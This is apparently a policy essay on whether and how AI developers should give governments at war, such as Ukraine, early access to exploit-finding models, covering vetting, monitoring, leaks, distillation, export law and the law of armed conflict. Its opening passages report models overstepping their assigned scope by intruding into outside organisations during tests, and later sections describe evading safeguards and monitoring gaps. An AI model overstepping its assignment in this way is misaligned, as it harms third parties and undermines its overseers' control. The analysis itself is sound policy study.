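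These incidents matter for early access because they can happen even when the recipient is honest. A ministry could ask a model to test the ministry's own website and find that the model had broken into a company abroad. The company would see an intrusion that began on a government's account, and in wartime it might not believe it was an accident. None of the four protective services could have caused such an incident. A faulty filter turns away genuine visitors and a faulty protection program may block a harmless file, but in both cases the client suffers the damage.

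Three intrusions don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Cyber with a tempting service gives a rough idea. At the same failure rate of 0.07 per cent, a ministry that ran 200 sessions a day would see about one trespass a week, though not every trespass would do harm. The true number could be much lower, since OpenAI put the temptation there on purpose, or higher with a model that nobody had trained to stay within its assignment.

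The ministry can reduce the danger by giving the model a copy of its software on machines with no outside connection. That works well for the upload program but not for a penetration test of a live network. Anthropic's experience shows that even the developer's own tests can reach real organisations.

### The case for giving access anyway

States that want to attack already have the means. Healey and Daniel call the United States one of the earliest and most prolific users of offensive cyber capabilities, and the IT Army needed only simple tools and a Telegram channel. The executives who protested against the suspension in June wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Kommersant, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that an unnamed source close to Anthropic said that if nobody used Mythos to build attacking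 agents, adversaries would find a way to build their own.

This argument is persuasive about the NSA, which would carry on without Mythos, but less so about a government with a few dozen capable hackers, since GPT-6 Cyber built several times as many working Linux exploits as an older model. If other models are nearly as good, a defender also loses less by not getting this one.

Defenders also have to find flaws before they can fix them, and a rule against searching would mainly help intruders. This is the best argument for early access, but it doesn't justify everything the access tiers offer. The ministry can usually repair the overflow without a polished exploit, and it never needs to hide the flaw from the vendor.

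Kelly's remark about survival suggests another argument for access: a country may lawfully hit back at an invader. If Ukrainian hackers disable a Russian unit's communications, they may be protecting a town as surely as a filter protects a website. CSIS, however, calls the legality of wartime cyberattacks a grey area, especially where foreign volunteers take part. Even if the counter-attack is lawful, a developer that relies on this argument is no longer claiming to help only with defence. It is helping to arm one side. That may well be right in Ukraine's case, but the firms that filtered traffic and stored land registers are not a precedent for it. Nor does the right to hit back at Russia entitle Ukraine to have the other 9,800 customers go without a patch while it does so.

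## Vetting, monitoring and copying

Only someone who controls a website's public address record can route the site's traffic through a filter, so signing up proves almost everything the filtering provider needs to know. An impostor would gain only protection for a site they already controlled. The provider may also turn away sanctioned clients, as Cloudflare did in 2022, but it doesn't have to ask how a client will use the protected website.

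An AI developer has to ask much more before it lets the ministry use a model that builds exploits. It needs to know who will send the requests, whether those people are allowed to attack the systems they name, and what they want the results for. It can use identity documents to check who they are. Permission is harder to check, because the code of the photo-upload program looks the same whether the ministry or a thief submits it. Purpose is harder still, because it can change after approval. An official who wants to repair the program in May could have a new superior in September who wants to break into somebody else's copy.

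### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI requires individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue to have a paid plan, verify their identity and secure their account with a hardware key. The key is a small device the user needs to log in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. People who already had access had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

Organisations may have to describe their security team, the defensive work they want to do and the account they will use. OpenAI then weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen security for others. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Daybreak Red requires stronger verification. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks the customer's security setup and accepts requests only from approved network addresses. After approval, an administrator must still turn on the relaxed safeguards for particular staff or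 projects.

Customers may test only systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell their access or extend it to outsiders. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for staying within these limits, so it relies largely on the customer's assurance that a target is allowed. A filtering provider, by contrast, gets technical proof that its client controls the website.

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June 2026, it said that each would have to meet its security requirements before gaining access. It did not list those requirements in the announcement, so outsiders can't compare them with OpenAI's. For models on general sale, Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, such as Russia. In June, however, it could not sort users by nationality and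 had to shut off two models for everyone.

These checks work best against impostors and criminals, who need to hide who they are. A real government ministry will easily pass an identity check, which can't show whether it will later give a flaw to an intelligence service. Checks on how the ministry uses the model would have to continue for as long as it has access, so it matters how much of that use the developer can see.

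### What a cloud host could not see

A cloud host may know very little about its clients' work. In a May statement on its technology in Israel and Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did in other companies' clouds.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published allegations that an Israeli military intelligence unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. GeekWire identified the unit as Unit 8200 and noted that Microsoft would continue to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

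Microsoft used its own business records for the review and did not open the unit's files. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*, Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

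Microsoft may have acted too late to make much difference. According to GeekWire, the Guardian reported that the unit moved its data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft withdrew the services about seven weeks after the unit moved its data. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian.

The same privacy protects honest clients. Ukraine's ministries would have had good reason to object if Microsoft's staff could browse the population register. But a host that promises not to look at its clients' data gives up its best chance of noticing misuse, and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers or its own billing records.

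### What an AI developer can see

An AI developer's machines must process every request in readable form for the model to answer it, so the developer can screen requests before the answers go out. OpenAI says that when activity looks unsafe, it may block the answer, send the request to a less capable model or take action against the account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated checks and investigations. The bans show that monitoring catches some offenders, but not how many it misses.

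Misuse may be visible only across a series of requests. One question about how the upload program handles file names is ordinary, but three hundred questions about a program that the ministry doesn't use, sent from five accounts over two weeks, deserve review. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for keeping requests and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days. By default no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags them, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

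Some customers refuse this, so both companies have developed alternatives. The table shows four arrangements and who would learn about a suspicious pattern in each.

| Arrangement | Where the requests and answers are kept | Who learns of a suspicious pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that offers the model | Anthropic's automated systems and, if necessary, its reviewers |
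| OpenAI's zero data retention | Nowhere after OpenAI has processed the request | Nobody at OpenAI, because its systems judge each request separately |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | On the customer's own infrastructure | The customer in full, while OpenAI learns the type and severity |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's own staff |

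OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). By late November, customers had to set it up before using GPT-6 Cyber without data retention. OpenAI can act on the warnings it receives but can't read the requests behind them. It could learn that a ministry's activity fell into a serious category, but not whether the target was the ministry's test server or a bank in Moscow.

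Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends warnings directly to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to review them. This is a good design for a bank whose credentials have been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the customer were a ministry that had decided to attack, since the ministry would receive the warnings about its own conduct. Automated filters would still block certain requests.

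Zero retention has already hidden misuse in another field. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for virologists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform used a zero-retention service, which concealed the content of the virologists' requests. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

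Competition may push developers to monitor their customers less. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's promise of privacy with Anthropic's 30-day data-retention rule. Anthropic announced its own alternative the next month, after consulting more than 100 customers. Governments at war have especially strong reasons to ask for secrecy, and are also the customers most likely to have a use for an exploit.

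A developer that retains records of its client's use can see much more of what the client is doing than Microsoft could see of Unit 8200's work. It can block a single request, or suspend one employee's access without cutting off the ministry. This can make AI access the more controllable kind of help, at least while the client is using it.

Even complete logs can fail to reveal misuse as it happens. Suppose the ministry asks the model to test its own copy of the upload program and receives a working exploit. Every request is within the rules. An official then copies the exploit to a laptop that has no connection to the developer and uses it against another of the vendor's customers. Investigators could later use the logs to work out where the exploit could have come from, but nothing in them would have looked wrong at the time.

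### Help that reached the wrong people

Russian forces obtained Starlink terminals and used them in the war against Ukraine. Terminals can be captured or resold, and they work for whoever has them unless SpaceX knows which ones to block. SpaceX can't solve this by cutting off service to an area, because the two armies are often only a few kilometres apart and Ukrainian units would lose their connections too.

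In 2026 Ukraine began registering its users' Starlink terminals, and SpaceX blocked unauthorised ones. A register distinguishes Ukrainian users from Russian ones better than blocking by location does, but it has to be kept up to date. A Ukrainian unit that forgets to register loses its link, and a registered terminal that Russian troops capture keeps working until somebody reports it. A blocked terminal is useless immediately, and having used it does not teach its new owner how to build another.

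The best-known case of diverted AI access began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access that day and were still using the model two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. The Next Web reports that the company had found no evidence that the access reached its core systems.

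The evidence that strangers used the model is therefore fairly good, but the claim that they did no harm comes from one anonymous person. It is unclear whether Anthropic's monitoring had noticed them before Bloomberg asked. The leak reportedly involved someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. It did not come from a Glasswing partner, so even perfect vetting of the partners would not have prevented it.

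David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, and the tier its members are moving to allows each up to 25 users, or up to 5,000 people in total. If each person has a one in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of passing on access in a given year, the chance that at least one of 5,000 does so is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. This supports Lindner's argument that the total risk grows quickly with the number of users. He also concluded, without offering evidence, that China must already have breached the model.

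Thieves can also take over an honest customer's account. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole a company's credentials for an AI service and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. OpenAI's hardware keys and lists of approved network addresses guard against this, since a stolen credential is much less useful if it works only from the ministry's own network.

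### Russia-linked attacks with ordinary models

The same report describes a group that used Anthropic's Claude models to spy on Ukraine. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a set of hackers. The US government has tied Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Internazionale.

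The group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic says the group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

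Anthropic is the main source for this and has an interest in showing that it catches spies. But it has the logs, and Microsoft had independently described one part of the operation in July. The attribution to Russia is less certain than the account of what the group did, because Anthropic infers it from the group's methods, its targets and one Russian-speaking operator.

The attackers misused models on general sale, so this does not show that early access leaked to Russia. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models during the period, which is some evidence that restricting access and adding safeguards kept the strongest models out of these attacks. It is also evidence that attackers can do a great deal of damage without those models. Anthropic argues that AI currently poses a more pronounced risk by helping with every stage of an attack than by building exploits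 in large numbers. Even if a developer carefully restricts its best vulnerability finder, Ukraine still faces opponents who use cheaper models to write deceptive emails and disguise malware.

### Stolen weights and distillation

The people who had access to Mythos Preview in April could use it only through Anthropic's systems. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without Anthropic, and the company could not see their requests or cut off their access. The thief could also train the model further to remove its refusals, as OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

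A traffic filter contains nothing as useful to steal as an AI model. A thief who copied all of Cloudflare's software and filtering rules would still lack the network of data centres that absorbs a 100 Gbit/s flood. Even with such a network, the thief would have a filter that can protect websites but can't break into them. The rules might help attackers disguise their traffic, so secrecy has some value. But Cloudflare could change the rules after a theft, whereas a developer can't change a stolen copy of a model.

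Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. A lab sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the questions are pieces of code and the answers explain what is wrong with them, the new model gets better at finding flaws such as an unchecked file name. The copy is rarely as good as the original, but making it costs much less than developing the same ability independently. Developers also use distillation legitimately, to make smaller versions of their own models.

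Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation by seven Chinese labs since February 2026. The largest campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It also alleges that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, deliberately targeted cyber capabilities before releasing GLM 5.3. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and the leading model of another US developer, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account needs outside confirmation. If it is accurate, one developer's safeguards may shift some of the copying to another developer's models.

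Anthropic had seen no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are closed to the public. Restricting access therefore seems to have protected them from large-scale copying so far. But counting requests would not always be enough to identify a dishonest recipient. Xiaomi's campaign, the smallest for which Anthropic gives a total, involved about 400,000 requests in 20 days. An organisation with 75 approved users would match that if each sent about 270 requests a day, which is not many when software agents send them. Anthropic also says a lab can make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

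Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, copies the model's abilities but not its safeguards. Whoever trains the new model decides what it will refuse, and if they release its weights, nobody can check who uses it. Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can acquire dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied answers contain little about cybersecurity, because it also picks up general reasoning skills. A developer therefore can't prevent others from copying its model's cyber capabilities just by blocking questions about hacking.

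### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic had reason to urge its partners to hurry, and it didn't say what a model must be able to do to count as Mythos-class. By November, at least one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, was comparable on one task, as it found Firefox flaws that the Mythos search had missed. OpenAI also restricts access to that model, so this result doesn't show that attackers can get an equivalent.

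The UK AI Security Institute gave a shorter estimate in July 2026, when it put two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 4 to 7 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. Two models are a small sample, and success on test tasks may not carry over to a defended network. The gap could also widen if developers get better at preventing distillation or if labs stop releasing their weights. The estimate is still the more useful one for judging a policy of exclusion, because once a model of a given strength can be downloaded, a Russian agency can use it without applying to anyone.

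If the lead is only a few months, refusing a recipient access gives less protection than it appears to. A government that Anthropic has doubts about and turns away in June might download a similar model by the following January. This weakens the case for exclusion but doesn't remove it, because several months with a tool that finds zero-days can matter a great deal during a war. A later, weaker copy may also find fewer flaws once defenders have repaired the easiest ones.

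A short lead also makes early access less useful to a defender, because the benefit depends on how many flaws the ministry repairs before attackers can find them too. Suppose the ministry finds all its flaws on the first day and fixes a constant share of the remaining ones each month, at the same two rates as in the earlier example.

| Length of the lead | Repaired at 10 per cent a month | Repaired at 25 per cent a month |
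|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 34 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 6 months | 47 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 7 months | 52 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 12 months | 72 per cent | 97 per cent |

At the slower rate, about two-thirds of the flaws are still open at the end of a four-month lead. Raising the repair rate to 25 per cent fixes almost as many flaws in four months as the slower rate does in twelve. A developer that wants to help the ministry may therefore do more good by paying programmers to write and install patches than by sending the model a few weeks earlier. The calculation overstates the benefit of early access in one respect, because no search finds every flaw on the first day.

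A recipient that gets each new model early can keep a lead of several months for years, as long as the developer keeps granting access and stays ahead. The recipient then depends on the developer's decision each time, though the repairs from each round remain in place. The filter in Kyiv doesn't depend on a lead, because it works just as well after Russia acquires a filter of its own.

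## Who decides, and which law applies

In 2022, a firm that wanted to filter traffic for a Ukrainian ministry needed the ministry's agreement and had to obey sanctions law, but it did not need US government approval to take the client. An AI developer's position is less certain. As of early December 2026, no published US rule generally requires it to get permission before a friendly foreign ministry uses a model on its servers, but in June the Commerce Department demanded a licence for that kind of use.

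### Company discretion and public authority

One argument for letting firms choose is that they can act quickly. Microsoft could block Foxblade within hours because it didn't have to wait for a committee. Early access is rarely that urgent, since searching and repairing a ministry's code takes weeks or months. But if a developer's lead is only four months, a 30-day government review still uses up a quarter of it.

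Firms also know things that governments don't. Pell quotes Chris Inglis, then the US national cyber director, as saying that people often overestimate what a government knows and underestimate what the private sector knows. Microsoft's president complained that federal employees had more than once asked his company for information held elsewhere in the government because it was easier to get from Microsoft. Similarly, an AI developer knows best what its model can do and which requests look suspicious. That knowledge doesn't extend to how Moscow will react to an attack, which Musk reportedly tried to judge in the case of Kherson.

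A third consideration is independence from governments, because foreign customers have more reason to trust a firm that doesn't act on a government's behalf. A government can also easily punish a firm that needs its permission for every client. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in the dispute over the company's limits on military use. When the June order singled out the same company, some observers suspected retaliation. Nobody has proved it, but published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test.

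One argument for letting governments decide is that a developer's decision can endanger people who have no say in it. If Ukrainian officials used an exploit from an American model to stop Russian trains, Russia might blame the United States and retaliate against Americans. Voters can remove a government that misjudges this risk, but not a chief executive. States also license the export of weapons, which working exploits resemble. Intelligence services may also know that a particular ministry leaks information or is planning an attack, while the developer has only the ministry's word.

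These arguments justify public control over some decisions, but not every public body is a good judge. The NSA has a large part in the US process, but because it conducts hacking operations itself, it has its own reasons to want the strongest models and to care who else gets them. The case for oversight is also much stronger for building exploits than for a service that returns only patches, because a patched website in Kyiv poses little risk to anyone in another country.

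### What export law already covered

Export controls restrict what may cross a border. US export controls cover services, technology and information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules for products with both civilian and military uses.

A Starlink terminal is a physical product, so shipping one abroad falls under the ordinary rules on exporting goods. A traffic filter is different because the software stays on the provider's machines. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says that industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

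Governments had separately begun to control some hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate export controls, added rules on "intrusion software", meaning software that evades or defeats a computer's protections and then takes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. A working exploit for the ministry's upload program could meet this definition by making the program follow outside instructions. But the rules mainly cover products for generating, directing or delivering intrusion software, along with technology for developing it. They don't list the intrusion software itself.

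Security researchers objected that licence rules would stop them from warning foreign colleagues about flaws. In 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The United States' version took effect in March 2022 with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets firms send many controlled products abroad without a licence, with tighter limits for some governments and countries. A firm can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product against a computer system without the owner's permission.

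An American who finds the overflow can therefore explain it to a German vendor so the vendor can fix it. A company selling a ready-made system for breaking into phones would face much closer control. This distinction is useful for early access because it separates help with repairs from help with attacks without banning knowledge that serves both.

It's unclear whether these rules cover an AI model. They apply to software "specially designed" for work with intrusion software, and a general-purpose model that can also write exploits doesn't obviously qualify. A version trained for exploit work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, fits that description better. But if remote use isn't an export, the rules don't cover foreign customers who only send questions to the developer's servers, whichever kind of model they use.

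### The legal theory of the June order

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

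Commerce cited two sources of authority for the order. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order depended on treating the model as an item that Commerce can control and a foreigner's use of it as an export.

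The government has a reasonable argument. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) points out that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology. If officials thought someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, they could stop foreign access as a precaution and settle the technical dispute later. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported attack skills gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

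That worry doesn't easily explain the order's scope. The military-intelligence rule covers users from a defined set of countries, as the Harvard Law Review points out, but the order restricted all foreign nationals. A Canadian programmer needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Commerce could answer that spies use accounts in friendly countries, but the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

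In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one.

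It is also unclear exactly what Commerce was controlling. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and Mayer Brown found that the letter didn't identify that other thing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argue that frameworks built for single transfers of fixed information suit AI poorly. A regulator can inspect a blueprint that an engineer emails abroad, but a model writes a new answer to each request, so nobody can list in advance what the developer will "export".

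The dispute over remote use matters most for early access. Under the three advisory opinions, letting a ministry in Kyiv use a model in Virginia would not be an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. Commerce could instead regulate the model's answers, since an exploit sent to Kyiv is information crossing a border. This narrower theory would leave requests for patches largely unaffected.

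This is the strongest objection to the order because it relies on Commerce's own published advice. It might still have failed in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned against assuming that the government would lose, since courts give it considerable leeway on national security. Commerce formally withdrew the controls after 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The withdrawal removed the immediate problem but did not settle whether remote use is an export.

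### The executive order and the GPT-5.6 partner list

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that promised a much lighter approach. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It works as follows:

1. The government tests the cyber capabilities of AI models in a classified process, and the NSA's director decides which are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
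2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government may work together to choose those partners.

The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable AI tools, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that developers could decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

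The first public example came on 26 June, when OpenAI launched a preview of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked the company to restrict the launch, and that this was the US government's first such request to an American AI company before a release. OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

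That wording leaves open whether officials only received the list or could also reject names on it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the government approves each customer and about 20 partners had access at launch. OpenAI had not anticipated this arrangement. Approving each name gives the government a share of responsibility for the choice that it would not have if it only saw the list and could object in private.

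OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. It accepted the limits as a short-term step towards a wider release. Fortune (2026) notes that the company called its own arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI had a commercial interest in reaching more customers, but its objection also makes sense on defensive grounds, since partners can't use a model to repair their software while they wait for it.

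In April, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that US government applicants went through the same vetting as companies, and that OpenAI had begun briefing the United States' intelligence partners so that they could apply too. By June, the US government was helping to decide who else could have a new model.

The process may not have been entirely voluntary. Anthropic had also shown its new model to the government before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and Commerce still imposed the export controls days later. R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, calls the Anthropic order the approval regime that the executive order had disclaimed. That overstates the legal position, since the controls covered only two models and applied only to foreigners. But any developer asked to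 limit its next launch now knew that refusing might lead to export controls.

### What had replaced these arrangements by December

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration still hadn't published the text. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA had taken a key role in testing, but the agency's deputy director didn't name the participating companies. A foreign ministry therefore couldn't look up which models faced a review or on what grounds officials might object to giving the ministry access.

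On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent committee of each board. The accord is not legally binding and puts no agency in charge of enforcing it, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Its commitments cover how a company controls its models, so an auditor could confirm that the controls work without asking why one ministry gets access and another doesn't.

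Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means by about 1 February 2027. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and aimed to have the board committees meet by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report.

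The Commerce Department issued a binding rule on remote access in November, but it concerns chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop customers from avoiding export restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

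Under the new rule, the licence covers the shipment of chips but not the remote session. This fits the older view that remote use isn't an export, though it doesn't prove that Commerce has abandoned the theory behind the June order. The rule also formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Diffusion Rule had extended export controls to model weights, although the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing it. A gap in controls on weights is odd because they are the form of help that a developer can never take back.

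Developers therefore still choose most recipients, but the government can influence the choice through private requests, joint reviews and the threat of another letter. This arrangement is the hardest for outsiders to hold anyone accountable for, because a company can say it followed the government's wishes and officials can say the company acted voluntarily.

### When staff and systems lose protection

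In a war, firms must also consider the law on whom and what an enemy may attack. Programmers and engineers are normally civilians. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who does so may lawfully be attacked during that time and prosecuted later.

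The protocol doesn't define "direct part". The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a test in its 2009 *Interpretive Guidance*. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. It must cause that harm in one step or be an integral part of a specific operation that does. It must also be designed to help one side at the other's expense. Driving ammunition to a gun at the front meets the test, but making it in a factory doesn't.

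Equipment falls under a separate rule, Article 52(2), which makes an object a military objective if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A server can therefore be a lawful target even though the technician who maintains it is still a civilian. The attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain.

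Cloudflare's staff would almost certainly keep their protection while filtering traffic for a compensation website, because discarding hostile requests doesn't damage Russia's army. Their protection is less clear if the filter defends an army's command network. The Red Cross guidance treats defending military targets against enemy attack as direct participation, but it was written mainly with armed guards in mind. Michael Schmitt, a law professor who criticised the guidance in 2010, thought that strengthening one's own forces should count as direct participation, as well as weakening the enemy's. On his view, a technician who keeps an army's network running under attack is at greater risk of losing protection. Lawyers have not settled how much routine technical work counts.

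The equipment behind a satellite link is in more danger than the staff. A Starlink terminal is a military objective while soldiers use it to direct artillery, and the satellites that carry its signal may be too. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that commercial satellites used in the war could become legitimate targets for retaliation. An attacker would have to weigh the harm of also cutting off hospitals. SpaceX's engineers probably aren't taking a direct part in hostilities when they run a network for everyone in the country, but an engineer who adjusted coverage to guide one particular drone strike would be much closer to doing so.

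Model access raises a harder problem. Suppose a Ukrainian officer uses a model to find a flaw in the computers that schedule Russian military trains, and then write an exploit for a planned attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts applied existing law to cyber operations, treats finding vulnerabilities in a chosen target and designing malware for them as direct participation in hostilities. The experts excluded merely posting malware online for anyone to use. They disagreed about whether supplying malware counts when the supplier clearly knows that the buyer will attack but doesn't know the target.

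The officer in this example has clearly joined the attack. A developer's employee who approved the ministry's account months earlier looks more like the factory worker, while one who adapts the model to the railway's computers looks like a participant. In the ordinary case, which falls between these two, no employee picks a target, but the company's machines do work for which a human programmer would lose protection from attack. No treaty or settled practice covers this. In theory, that use could make the data centre a military objective, although striking one in the United States would mean attacking a country outside the war.

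Monitoring complicates the developer's position further. If its reviewers see the railway's computers named in the requests, the company knows the target and has a strong legal reason to block the work, in addition to any ethical one.

Whether an operation counts as direct participation also depends on its target. Under the Red Cross test, taking a bank's website offline would usually not count if it had no military effect. Much of what Ukraine's IT Army did may therefore have left its volunteers' protection intact, though Russian criminal law could still apply to them.

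### Neutrality, cables and arms

Neutrality law governs what states outside a war may do for those fighting it. Its main texts date from 1907, and they treat communications more leniently than weapons. Article 6 of Hague Convention XIII, on war at sea, bars a neutral state from supplying a warring state with ammunition or war material. Lawyers generally apply the same principle on land. However, Article 7 of Hague Convention V does not require a neutral state to stop private exporters from selling arms.

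Under Article 8 of the same convention, a neutral state need not "forbid or restrict" a warring state's use of telegraph cables, telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the neutral state or a private company owns the equipment. If the neutral state imposes restrictions, Article 9 requires it to apply them equally to both sides and to make private owners do the same.

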